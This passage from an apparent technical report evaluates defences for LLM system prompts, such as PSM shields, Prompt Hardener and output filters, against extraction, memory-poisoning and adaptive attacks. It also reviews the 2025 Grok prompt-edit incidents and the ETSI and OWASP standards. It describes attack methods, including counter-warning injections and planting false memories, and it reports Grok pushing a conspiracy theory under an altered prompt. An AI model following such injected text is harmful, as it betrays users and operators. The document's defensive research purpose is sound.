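For each system prompt, PSM has GPT-4o write a set of ordinary queries with good answers. A program converts answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then uses these to calculate how similar the target model's answer is to GPT-4o's, with and without the shield. It divides the similarity with the shield by the similarity without it. U is the average of these ratios, and a value of 1 means that the shield made no difference overall.

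The two measures combine into a single score, which the optimiser tries to lower:

Score = L + 100 × max(0, 0.9 − U).

A shield with a leakage of 0.65 and a usefulness of 0.92 scores 0.65, because differences in usefulness above 0.9 don't affect the score. One with a leakage of only 0.40 but a usefulness of 0.88 scores 0.40 + 100 × 0.02 = 2.40, which is worse. The penalty is severe because L can vary only between 0.39 and 1.39. Falling 0.01 short on usefulness raises the score as much as going from no leakage to a complete leak in every attack.

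### The loop

The search for a shield has four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini, acting as the optimiser, writes five shields that differ in wording and strategy.
2. A program tests each one against the 50 attacks and the ordinary queries, and calculates its score.
3. The program shows the optimiser the ten best shields so far, with their scores.
4. The optimiser looks for what the successful shields have in common and writes five new ones.

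Steps 2 to 4 repeat for up to ten rounds. With five shields per round, ten rounds require 2,500 attack responses for one system prompt, in addition to the ordinary queries. The developer runs all of these before release. Afterwards, the shield only adds a short passage to each request.

### Results on three models

Jawad and Brunel tested PSM on GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, three of OpenAI's smaller models. They used 30 system prompts written for applications such as customer support, and 30 that set short, varied tasks. The attacks came from published collections not used during optimisation. Raccoon contains 59 extraction templates, and a variant adds a request for the answer in another language. The other two contain 22 polite requests and 110 commands to override earlier instructions. An LLM judge decided whether each response conveyed the full meaning of the system prompt.

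The table gives the average attack success rate, in per cent, on the application prompts. Each cell lists the rates for GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, in that order, and a dash marks a combination with no reported result.

| Defence | Raccoon | Raccoon, other language | Polite requests | Override commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 / 59 / 27 | 35 / 59 / 17 | 54 / 78 / 32 | 42 / 34 / 27 |
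| Decoy instruction before the prompt | 39 / 41 / 32 | – | 54 / 62 / 40 | 42 / 32 / 33 |
| One sentence forbidding disclosure | 28 / 51 / 11 | – | 40 / 47 / 16 | 31 / 18 / 14 |
| Filter blocking any five-word match | 18 / 3 / 5 | 32 / 48 / 11 | – | – |
| PSM | 8 / 5 / 4 | 9 / 6 / 3 | 13 / 4 / 6 | 8 / 2 / 6 |

On the short tasks, PSM's rates were between 0% and 6%. It beat the decoy and the single sentence in nearly every case and tied in the rest. The weak result for the single sentence fits JustAsk's finding that a general non-disclosure instruction helped only slightly. PSM also resisted attacks that asked for another language, which none of the 50 attacks in the loop had emphasised, so the shields had generalised beyond those attacks.

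The output filter did better than PSM on GPT-4.1-mini when attackers used the standard Raccoon templates (3% against 5%). The filter failed when attackers asked for a translation, because a French reply shares no five-word sequence with the English prompt. A developer could use both, since the filter checks the output and PSM changes the input.

GPT-5-mini, the newest of the three models, leaked the most under PSM in all four columns, although GPT-4.1-mini leaked more in three of them without a defence. Jawad and Brunel also counted near-verbatim leaks (ROUGE-L recall above 0.9). Without a defence, GPT-5-mini produced these in at most 2% of cases, while the judge found leaks in 42% to 54%, so the model was evidently paraphrasing. This may explain its results under PSM, because an optimiser that counts shared words gets little guidance from paraphrases.

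The averages also don't show how many prompts an attacker could obtain. A 5% average over 59 attacks could mean that three attacks extracted every prompt and the other 56 extracted none. PSM's rewriting loop focuses on the most successful attack, but the published results average over all of them. In the Keysight test, a prompt counted as leaked if any technique in a family worked, so the test's leak rates are higher for the same degree of protection.

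Neither measure would count a reply that contained only Harrow Vale's password as a successful extraction, because the judge required the whole meaning of the prompt and the near-verbatim count required nine-tenths of its words.

Average usefulness ranged from 99.7% to 114.8% of the unprotected level. Jawad and Brunel conclude that the shields did no harm, which may be right, but an average of ratios can hide losses. If nine answers out of ten become 5% less useful and the tenth, which was poor before, becomes three times as useful, the average is 115.5%. The share of queries whose answers got clearly worse would be more informative.

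The study does not show how much the loop contributes. Jawad and Brunel compare the finished shields with a single handwritten sentence, but not with the best of the first five shields that GPT-4o-mini wrote. Those five might already have included a good one, as the Keysight results for one-pass rewriting suggest. If so, a developer could avoid generating most of the 2,500 attack responses.

### Hardening with a checklist

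Prompt Hardener, an open-source tool from the Japanese software company Cybozu, also rewrites prompts in a loop, but it aims for a high score on a checklist instead of a low leak rate. The abstract of a BSides Las Vegas talk, *Prompt Hardener* (2025), promotes the tool as an improvement on the "ad hoc, manual methods" that most developers use. According to slides on Speaker Deck, Cybozu wanted to avoid reworking finished prompts after late security reviews.

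The checklist covers five techniques, as Yuasa explains in *Prompt Hardenerでプロンプトインジェクションを緩和する*, a guide from Cybozu's security team:

- Put tags around the user's text and replace its spaces with an unusual character, so that the model can recognise it as data. Security researchers call this spotlighting.
- Enclose the developer's instructions in tags with a random name.
- Tell the model to refuse new instructions, changes of persona and attempts to read the prompt.
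- Keep text from users out of system messages.
- Remove secrets.

A language model marks the prompt out of ten on each of ten items and suggests changes. The tool then rewrites the prompt and marks it again, repeating this until the average mark reaches a threshold or the tool reaches its limit on rounds. Yuasa's example prompt is for summarising comments and contains an access key. Its mark rises from 0.40 to 9.80 after one rewrite.

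Part of that gain is a real repair, because the new prompt no longer contains the access key. The rest shows only that the new prompt includes the text on the checklist, which may not mean fewer successful attacks. Eight of the ten checklist items correspond closely to the eight weaknesses in Mend.io's documentation, and the same doubt applies to Mend.io's automatic suggestions. Prompt Hardener can also run attack tests, but its rewriting loop does not use the results. PSM does respond to measured leaks, but it only adds text, so it would leave the access key in the prompt.

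In the guide, Yuasa warns that no known method fully prevents prompt injection and recommends giving the model as few permissions as possible. Cybozu, in November 2025 slides about its business software kintone, describes hardening as a way to make injection more difficult and places it in the first of five layers of defence. The other four cover guardrails, tools, output and monitoring.

### Hardening against other attacks

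Prompts also have to withstand attacks other than extraction. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that remember facts about their users between conversations. The attacker plants text in a document or web page to make the assistant store a false memory, for example that the user always wants exported files sent to a particular address. The memory has no effect until a later conversation in which it seems relevant. GPT-5.5 stored such memories in up to 99.8% of tests. When a separate program managed the memory, the assistant behaved as the attacker intended in 41.0% to 73.9% of the later conversations that tested its replies.

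The defences in this study included evolutionary hardening, which, like PSM, keeps the best prompts and generates variations on them. Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that some defences reduced the planting of memories but "remain brittle across models and adaptive attacks". Optimising a shield with PSM's 50 attacks would not train it to resist this threat, because the attacker never asks for the prompt.

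Attackers can also automate their attacks. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the planted text with a loop much like AutoDojo's. A developer who hardens a prompt by repeated trial can expect attackers to refine their text the same way.

### When the attacker knows about the hardening

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, tested attacks tailored to a particular hardened prompt. In their system, a conventional program called a solver answers a yes-or-no question in logic, a second program checks the answer, and a language model explains the result to the user. The attacker cannot change the solver's answer, but tries to make the model report the opposite by adding text to the formula or to a note beside it.

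Huang and Deng compared an ordinary system prompt with a handwritten hardened one. The hardened prompt warned that formulas and notes were untrusted and said the solver's answer was authoritative. The success rate across four kinds of attack fell from 61% with the ordinary prompt to 14% with the hardened one.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 91% | 26% |
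| Gemma 3 12B | 81% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 53% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 28% | 1% |

They then wrote two attacks to counter the warning. The first claimed that the warning did not apply to this particular note, and it succeeded 43% of the time, down from 64% without hardening. The second claimed that the warning was a mistake, and it succeeded 22% of the time, down from 75%. The warning therefore still prevented some failures even when the attacker knew about it. But a developer who had tested only the four original attacks would have expected a success rate of 14%, about a third of the stronger new attack's rate.

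Hardening did not make the remaining failures easier to detect either. In just over half of them, both with and without the warning, the model repeated the solver's answer correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion. A monitor that checked only whether the model had repeated the answer correctly would have missed these failures.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a test closer to PSM's problem in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*. Their attack reconstructs a long system prompt section by section, using each response to decide what to ask next. They tried it on chatbots running GPT-4o, with and without an added instruction to ignore requests for the prompt. With the instruction, the attack recovered 14.6% of important terms, such as tool names and constraints, down from 49.9%. The reconstructed prompt's overall similarity in meaning to the original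 fell much less, from 81.4% to 72.6%. The instruction would hinder an attacker who needs a tool's exact name, but a competitor who wants to imitate the service would still get the general idea.

None of Li and colleagues' attacks was designed to get around the instruction, so a determined attacker would probably recover more. The instruction had little effect on some of the older attacks in the comparison. One of them, PRSA, asks the assistant to introduce itself and infers the prompt from the reply. It recovered slightly more with the defence (7.4% of terms) than without it (5.4%). An instruction to keep the prompt secret does not apply to such a question, and a useful assistant has to describe what it can do.

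Li and colleagues also measured how much an extracted prompt helps with a later attack. On the chatbots, prompt injection succeeded 13.3% of the time without an extracted prompt and 76.7% of the time with the one their method recovered. The comparison exaggerates the benefit because the wording of the injection also changed. Injection still succeeded 40.7% of the time with prompts from one rival method, even though those prompts contained almost none of the right terms.

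### "The Attacker Moves Second"

The broadest evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported near-zero attack success rates, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Three of the 12 defences worked by changing the prompt. One was spotlighting, which Prompt Hardener also uses, and another repeated the user's request after the untrusted text. A fixed set of attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these two, but an automated search that revised its attacks in response to the results succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The third, RPO, uses an optimiser to find defensive text, as PSM does, but targets jailbreaks. Two automated attacks broke it 98%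 and 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without the prompt defences.

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of defences and scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A defence that survives an automated attacker may therefore still fail against people. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test cannot prove a defence robust. At best, testers can try as hard as possible to break it and fail.

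Nasr and colleagues did not test resistance to extraction, and they did their work before PSM existed, so PSM's shields might hold up better. However, Jawad and Brunel support PSM with the kind of evidence that Nasr and colleagues criticise, namely low success rates for fixed collections of attacks written by people who had never seen the shield.

### The case for hardening anyway

Defenders of hardening can reply that most attackers have fewer resources than 500 competitors or a research team with a large computing budget. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample resources because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. Cybozu claims only that hardening makes attacks more difficult. A shield also takes few resources to run, and Huang and Deng's warning remained partly effective against an attacker who knew about it.

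The strength of this reply depends on how easily an attacker can try again. Suppose an attacker picks Raccoon attacks at random and every application prompt on GPT-5-mini leaks at the average rate. The attacker would need 2.4 attempts on average without a defence and 12.5 with PSM. If each attempt is a free chat message, the shield delays the attacker by a few minutes. If Harrow Vale locks an account after three suspicious messages, the same shield would stop most attackers before they succeeded. Hardening is therefore more useful in an application that limits and monitors attempts. It also quickly becomes less useful once somebody publishes an attack that works, because everyone else can copy it.

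The bank would do better to enforce passwords and permissions outside the model, as OWASP and David C both recommend. Huang and Deng give a short proof of why this works where a warning fails. In their system, the correct conclusion follows mechanically from the solver's answer, so ordinary software can print it and leave the model to write the explanation. The software's conclusion is then correct whatever the attacker makes the model write, as long as someone has translated the user's question into logic correctly.

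Harrow Vale could treat account balances the same way. The application would take the balance from the account service and display it in a separate box, so that text hidden in a payment reference could not alter it.

This approach works only where software can determine the right result from trusted data. Software cannot judge whether a letter about a power of attorney is convincing, or what tone to take with a bereaved customer. Strict enforcement may also block legitimate work, as CaMeL did in the AutoDojo tests. The approach also cannot hide the prompt's wording, since the model has to read the prompt to follow it. A company that regards its wording as a trade secret, the case Jawad and Brunel consider, can only use shields and output filters, and should assume that a persistent attacker will eventually recover at least the substance of the prompt.

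### Testing a hardened prompt

Jawad and Brunel kept their test attacks out of the optimisation loop, which is more rigorous than hardening and testing a prompt with the same list. But Raccoon and the 50 attacks in the loop both include formatting requests. A stricter test would hold back whole families of attacks. For example, the optimiser could work with direct requests and formatting tasks, while the testers could use long conversations and attacks like PRSA that infer the prompt from ordinary replies.

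The testers should then attack the finished shield with full access to its text. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human red teamers the details of every defence, because secrecy rarely lasts. An automated attacker should have at least as many rounds as the optimiser had. For PSM, this means ten rounds of five attempts, and the attacker should see the result of each. The most useful figure to report is the share of prompts that leaked to at least one attack. A dummy password would again help the testers detect leaks of short secrets.

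Ordinary tasks need equal care. Harrow Vale's customers ask what the assistant can do, what the transfer limit is and why it refused a request. Honest answers reveal part of the prompt, so these are the answers an overcautious shield is most likely to spoil. Testers should include many such questions and count refusals directly, because a polite refusal may resemble a good answer closely enough to earn a decent similarity score.

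Finally, the bank should repeat the test whenever it changes the model. Jawad and Brunel optimised each shield on a particular model and left the question of whether shields transfer to future work. In Huang and Deng's results, Qwen with an ordinary prompt was about as resistant as gpt-oss-20B with a hardened one (28% and 26%), so changing the model can matter as much as hardening the prompt. The bank should test the new model with and without the shield. If the model leaks as rarely without the shield as with it, the bank can remove the shield and avoid the refusals it causes. If the new model leaks more with the shield than the old model did, the bank should run the optimiser again before release.

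## Unauthorised edits to Grok's system prompt and what standards require

The tests described so far check whether an attacker can read or override a fixed system prompt. In May 2025, someone edited the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot. The edit made Grok raise a political topic in replies to unrelated posts, and xAI said it was unauthorised.

### The edit of 14 May 2025

Grok has an account on the social network X that replies when a user tags it in a post. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) quotes the start of xAI's statement, which says the change to Grok's system prompt was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*, reported that Grok replied to dozens of posts that day with information about "white genocide" in South Africa,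 a conspiracy theory, even when the posts were about something else.

xAI posted its explanation on Thursday. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke the company's internal policies, according to the statement as IT-Online quotes it. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the edit got round it.

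*xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that the company did not disclose who the employee was or how they edited the prompt. Grok told users that its prompt told it to accept the white genocide story as real and to include it in unrelated answers. A model can invent such details, but this account matches Grok's behaviour.

This was the second such case in three months. In February, Grok briefly censored some sources critical of Donald Trump and xAI's owner, Elon Musk. xAI blamed an unauthorised prompt change then too, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

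After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and invite comments on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

The extra checks address the cause, if they work. The monitoring team can only shorten an incident, because it starts from answers that Grok has already posted. Publishing the prompt is more useful against changes that xAI has approved and the public finds objectionable than against unauthorised ones. Someone who bypasses the review and edits the live prompt has no reason to update the public copy. An outsider could try to extract the live prompt and compare the two, but the extraction would have to be very accurate. JustAsk's extraction from Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, was too rough a match for the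 published prompt to reveal one added sentence.

A dated record of the live prompt would also have helped determine which answers the edit affected. Around the same time, Grok questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust. The Decoder noted that xAI had not clarified whether the edit of 14 May was responsible.

### Old instructions in July 2025

In July, Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, and xAI reversed some recent prompt changes. In a statement on 12 July, the company blamed a combination of code and instructions, and said the underlying language model was not at fault. For 16 hours, an update to software that helps assemble the model's input had brought back instructions that xAI had retired. xAI then experimented with the wording to find out which of those instructions caused the behaviour. It singled out lines that told Grok to match the tone of the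 post it was answering and not to worry about offending people.

A reviewer who read only the approved prompt file would have missed this problem, because the software was adding text from elsewhere. To catch it, xAI would have had to check the complete input the model received.

### Why attack tests miss an altered prompt

The 14 May edit was in the system prompt, so it carried the developer's authority. Grok could have resisted every prompt injection and still repeated the political message. It could also have kept the altered prompt as secret as the original. A tester who extracted the prompt might have seen the new sentence, but would have needed the approved version to know it was unauthorised.

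PromptPex, which generates tests from the rules in a prompt, would probably have counted the off-topic replies as correct, because they complied with the prompt in use. Tests run before release can also miss unauthorised edits, because they examine the text the developer intends to release, and an edit can come at any time afterwards.

Ordinary software teams have long used controls against this kind of change. Suppose a Harrow Vale employee wants to raise the transfer limit in the assistant's prompt from £2,000 to £200,000.

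- **Restricted write access.** Only the bank's deployment software can write to the live prompt. The employee can propose a change but can't make it directly.
- **Review.** A second person has to approve the proposal.
- **Version history.** The system records who changed what and when, and keeps both versions of the text.
- **Regression tests.** Before the new prompt goes live, a program sends the assistant a fixed set of ordinary requests and checks that the answers are still right.
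- **Rollback.** If something goes wrong, the bank can restore the last approved version quickly.

These controls work only if the employee can't change the prompt another way. The bank can detect such a change with a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from a text. Changing a single character produces a different hash. The bank would store the hash of the approved prompt, and the application would recalculate it whenever it loaded the prompt. If the two differed, the application would not start and would alert the security team. The check has to run on a system that the employee can't alter. To catch a fault like the one in July, it also has to cover the assembled input, except the parts that are meant to vary, such as the date and the customer's messages.

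Regression tests would probably have caught the Grok edit if xAI had run them on the live system, because the effect appeared in answers on all sorts of subjects. If an edit spoils 5% of answers, 59 ordinary questions have a 95% chance of revealing it. The tests could miss a narrower edit, such as an instruction about payments to one particular account, unless a question happened to involve that account. Comparing hashes would catch both edits, but it can't detect a bad change that the reviewers have approved.

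### The UK code and the European standard

The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI (2025) is voluntary. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) used it as one basis for a European standard, EN 304 223 (techUK, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*). The current version of the standard is 2.1.1, from December 2025.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt the text and withdraw any conflicting standards. That deadline does not oblige companies to follow the standard. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the Estonian catalogue entry, lists no directive or regulation behind it. A customer can still require compliance in a contract. An organisation that claims to follow the standard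 must carry out due diligence on its external providers and should make sure they follow it too.

In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Under the provision that most closely matches the Grok incident, developers "should" keep an audit log of changes to system prompts and other configuration that affects how the system works. A company could therefore keep no such log and still claim to meet every requirement.

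However, under another provision, developers "shall" create an audit trail covering the operation and lifecycle management of the prompts built into a system. Documenting a prompt's lifecycle seems to require recording changes to it. One assessor could therefore fail a company for having no change log, while another could pass it by citing the specific provision.

Other requirements apply to a prompt only if the assessor reads them broadly. Developers and operators must keep their "assets" under version control and protect them. ETSI does not name prompts in that provision, although OWASP's *General controls* lists system prompts among the assets that a security programme should cover. Companies must also manage the security risks of updating a configuration option. ETSI elsewhere refers to "system prompts or other model configuration", so editing a prompt seems to count as such an update.

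ETSI requires testing before release, but only recommends new security tests after a "major" update, and does not define "major". The Grok edit may have been only a sentence or two, so it might not have counted as major. ETSI also recommends monitoring for sudden changes in behaviour, which could have caught the edit after it took effect. No provision requires a second person to approve a change.

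The ETSI standard contains no test procedure and no pass mark. Companies must test their systems "as part of a security assessment process", but they choose the attacks, the number of attempts and the acceptable failure rate. A companion document, TS 104 216, gives guidance on assessing conformance, but companies do not need to use it to conform.

### OWASP's verification standard

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* sets more specific requirements, which an assessor can check. The current version, 1.0, has 191 of them in 12 chapters. The standard is not binding by itself, but OWASP suggests using it in audits and when choosing suppliers. Level 1 requirements are for every AI system, level 2 for systems that handle sensitive data or make important decisions, and level 3 for cases such as critical infrastructure. OWASP recommends at least level 2 for most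 production systems, so that would be the natural target for Harrow Vale.

The April 2026 text of *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control* includes the control that failed at xAI. Under requirement 3.4.2, prompt templates must be kept in version control with a change history, and be reviewed and approved before deployment. The requirement is level 1, so OWASP considers it essential even for a low-risk internal tool.

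The table compares this text with ETSI's standard.

| Control | ETSI EN 304 223 | AISVS chapter on change control |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted write access | General duty to secure assets and review access controls | Development and production must not share a prompt store (level 1) |
| Review | No approval by a second person | Approved review before deployment (level 1) |
| Version history | Version control required, log of prompt changes recommended | Change history (level 1), and a permanent record of who changed what (level 2) |
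| Tests before release | Security assessment required | Safety evaluations with set pass and fail thresholds (level 1) |
| Rollback | Ability to restore a known good state recommended | Restoring the complete model state in one step (level 2) |

AISVS also has gaps. Requirement 3.4.2 does not bar authors from reviewing their own work. OWASP requires a separate reviewer for retraining a model, but only at level 3. Under another requirement, companies must sign model files cryptographically and reject altered files at load time. That requirement covers configurations but does not name prompts, so a company might sign its model and leave the prompt unprotected.

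According to *The first real standard for AI security* (2026), AISVS also requires system and developer messages to override user instructions. This protects against prompt injection but not against an edit to the system prompt itself, so Harrow Vale would need the change controls as well.

OWASP wants assessors to be able to establish conformance objectively, through testing, inspection or audit, according to the standard's *Preface*. This is realistic for review and version control, because an assessor can check in the repository whether each change has an approval. However, xAI had a review process, and it did not prevent the edit. A better check would be for an authorised tester to use an ordinary employee's account to try to add a harmless sentence to the live prompt without approval.

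OWASP's wording is less specific about attack tests. The company must set a pass threshold, but the requirement does not specify one, so Harrow Vale could decide that its assistant passes if it resists half of all attacks. OWASP also provides a wiki that suggests audit steps, tools and evidence for each requirement. This may make assessments more alike, but it does not set a common threshold.

Assessors also need to give the version when they cite a requirement, because OWASP warns that requirement numbers may change. In a listing for a June conference talk, OWASP (2026) still described the standard as having more than 400 requirements in 14 chapters, over twice as many requirements as in version 1.0.

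### Testing guides and government rules

OWASP's *AI Testing Guide*, also at version 1.0 and voluntary, is closer to a set of instructions for testers. OWASP presents it as a practical framework for testing whether AI systems are trustworthy, including under adversarial manipulation. Its tests are numbered, so testers can report which ones they ran.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a generative AI profile in 2024 to accompany its AI Risk Management Framework. The profile is voluntary and suggests actions for managing risk, but it doesn't set a pass mark for system prompts. OWASP describes AISVS as supplying testable technical controls for the framework.

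NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, has more force because US federal agencies have to use it. It already covers approving configuration changes and limiting who can make them, but an agency would have to decide that a system prompt counts as configuration for these controls to apply. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays, which are sets of controls selected from the catalogue and adapted to AI systems.

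The Australian Government's *Statement 7* similarly requires government agencies to apply version management throughout the development of an AI system. It lists the model, the datasets, the training algorithm and the hyperparameters (the settings for training), but not the system prompt. An agency could therefore follow the list and still leave its system prompt in a file that anyone can edit.

### An attempt at repeatable tests

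These documents mostly specify what an organisation should control, but a tester also needs attacks, a procedure and a way to record the results. In a University of Washington master's thesis, *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, Jannawar (2026) tried to supply these for OWASP's 2025 list of risks. The resulting software, AegisLLM, contains 279 attack prompts from security competitions and research papers. Jannawar assigned each prompt to at least one OWASP category.

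The software sends the attack prompts to an application at a fixed rate and saves the exact text of each one, the response and the time. An LLM judge, GPT-4o, then labels each attack as a success, a possible success or a failure, with a confidence score and reasons. A person has to review any label with confidence below 50 out of 100. Another tester can run the same files against the same application and compare the results line by line.

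Jannawar tested three versions of a chatbot built on a locally hosted model. The first had basic safety instructions. The second differed only in its system prompt, which had extra instructions to resist injection and refuse certain requests. The table shows how often attacks succeeded or possibly succeeded against the first two versions.

| OWASP 2025 category | Attacks | Basic prompt | Hardened prompt |
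|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and system prompt leakage | 85 | 69.4% | 28.2% |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 52 | 46.2% | 7.7% |
| Improper output handling | 30 | 50.0% | 20.0% |
| Misinformation | 30 | 43.3% | 13.3% |
| All | 197 | 56.3% | 19.3% |

The main results chapter gives lower overall rates, 39.8% and 13.6%, because Jannawar divided by all 279 attacks. Of these, 82 were for chatbots that retrieve documents and did not run against these two versions. Results from a fixed test set are comparable only if everyone also divides by the same number of attacks.

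The third chatbot could search a set of documents, some of them restricted. Of the 82 retrieval attacks, 33 succeeded (40.2%). Jannawar had planted ten unique strings, or canaries, in the restricted documents, and four appeared in the chatbot's replies. The canary result is the most reliable in the thesis, because a canary in a reply proves that restricted text leaked, however the judge rated the reply.

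Comparing the first two chatbots suggests that hardening worked against these attacks but may also have made the model more cautious in general. Jannawar intended the misinformation prompts as a control that hardening would not affect, yet their success rate fell by more than two-thirds. The library contains only attacks, so it can't be used to test whether the hardened chatbot also refused requests from honest users.

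Jannawar had two security professionals classify 91 responses without seeing the judge's labels. They agreed with the judge on 86 of them (94.5%). The published counts give a Cohen's kappa of about 0.90, which is very good agreement. Jannawar claims in the thesis that the judge never confused a success with a failure, but the professionals classified two of the judge's "success" responses as "failure".

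### Evolved attacks and manual testing

AegisLLM also has an adaptive part, which starts with ten known jailbreaks, scores the chatbot's responses, and has a language model rewrite the most promising attacks over several generations. The attacks succeeded against each of the three chatbots within three to five generations. Jannawar concludes that evolved attacks can break systems that resist every attack in the fixed library.

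The results do not support that conclusion. The fixed library had 34 successes and four possible successes against the hardened chatbot, and two of the successes came from the ten jailbreaks that the program started evolving from. The program may therefore have improved attacks that already worked. Jannawar also ran it only once on each chatbot.

The definition of success is doubtful too. The program declares a breakthrough when a response scores at least 0.85 on a formula that gives disclosure of information a weight of only 25%. If a response had full marks for everything else, it would need a disclosure score of only 0.4:

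0.75 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.85.

Novelty and length contribute up to 0.15, although neither makes a response more harmful.

In another experiment, Jannawar compared AegisLLM with an hour of manual testing on the hardened chatbot.

| | AegisLLM | Manual testing |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | About 18 minutes | About 60 minutes |
| First finding | About 3 minutes | About 12 minutes |
| Risk categories covered | 5 | 3 |
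| Findings | 34, plus 4 possible | 16 |
| Findings that the other method missed | 4 | 1 |

The software was faster and covered more categories, but the manual session found something the software had missed. The totals exaggerate the difference, however. AegisLLM reported 38 findings, of which the manual session had missed only four. If all 38 were distinct, the manual session would have found the other 34, but it found 16 in all. Several of the software's findings were probably the same flaw, triggered by different attacks. One session on one chatbot is too little to establish how the two methods compare in general.

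### Evidence that identifies the prompt

Jannawar recommends running AegisLLM after every change to the system prompt, the documents or the model, before the new version goes live. That is a sound rule for authorised changes, but the May edit at xAI bypassed the review, and an edit that bypasses the release process would also bypass this test. Even if the test had run, it would not have included the kind of ordinary question that revealed Grok's new behaviour.

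The records also omit the versions of the system prompt and the model, which matter for change control. Each row contains the attack, the response and the time. Jannawar suggests recording the configuration separately at the end of a test, but putting the hash of the prompt in every row would be safer. Harrow Vale could then prove that a good result belonged to the approved text, and would notice if the prompt had changed during the test. The bank would also have to protect these records, since an attacker could reuse the successful attacks they list.

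Published standards cover change control better than any other part of prompt assessment. An assessor can cite AISVS for version history and approved review, and ETSI for an audit trail. The attack categories also have shared names, although OWASP's names change from edition to edition.

How to measure resistance is much less settled. Suppose two firms assess Harrow Vale under ETSI's standard. One sends ten attacks once each and counts only exact copies of the password as leaks. The other spends a week adapting its attacks and counts paraphrases too. Both can report that they tested the assistant before release, and ETSI's text gives the bank no basis for preferring either result. A common procedure would have to specify the number of attempts, what counts as success and the acceptable failure rate. It would also need a set of ordinary requests for each type of application, and a check that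 the prompt under test matches the one in use.
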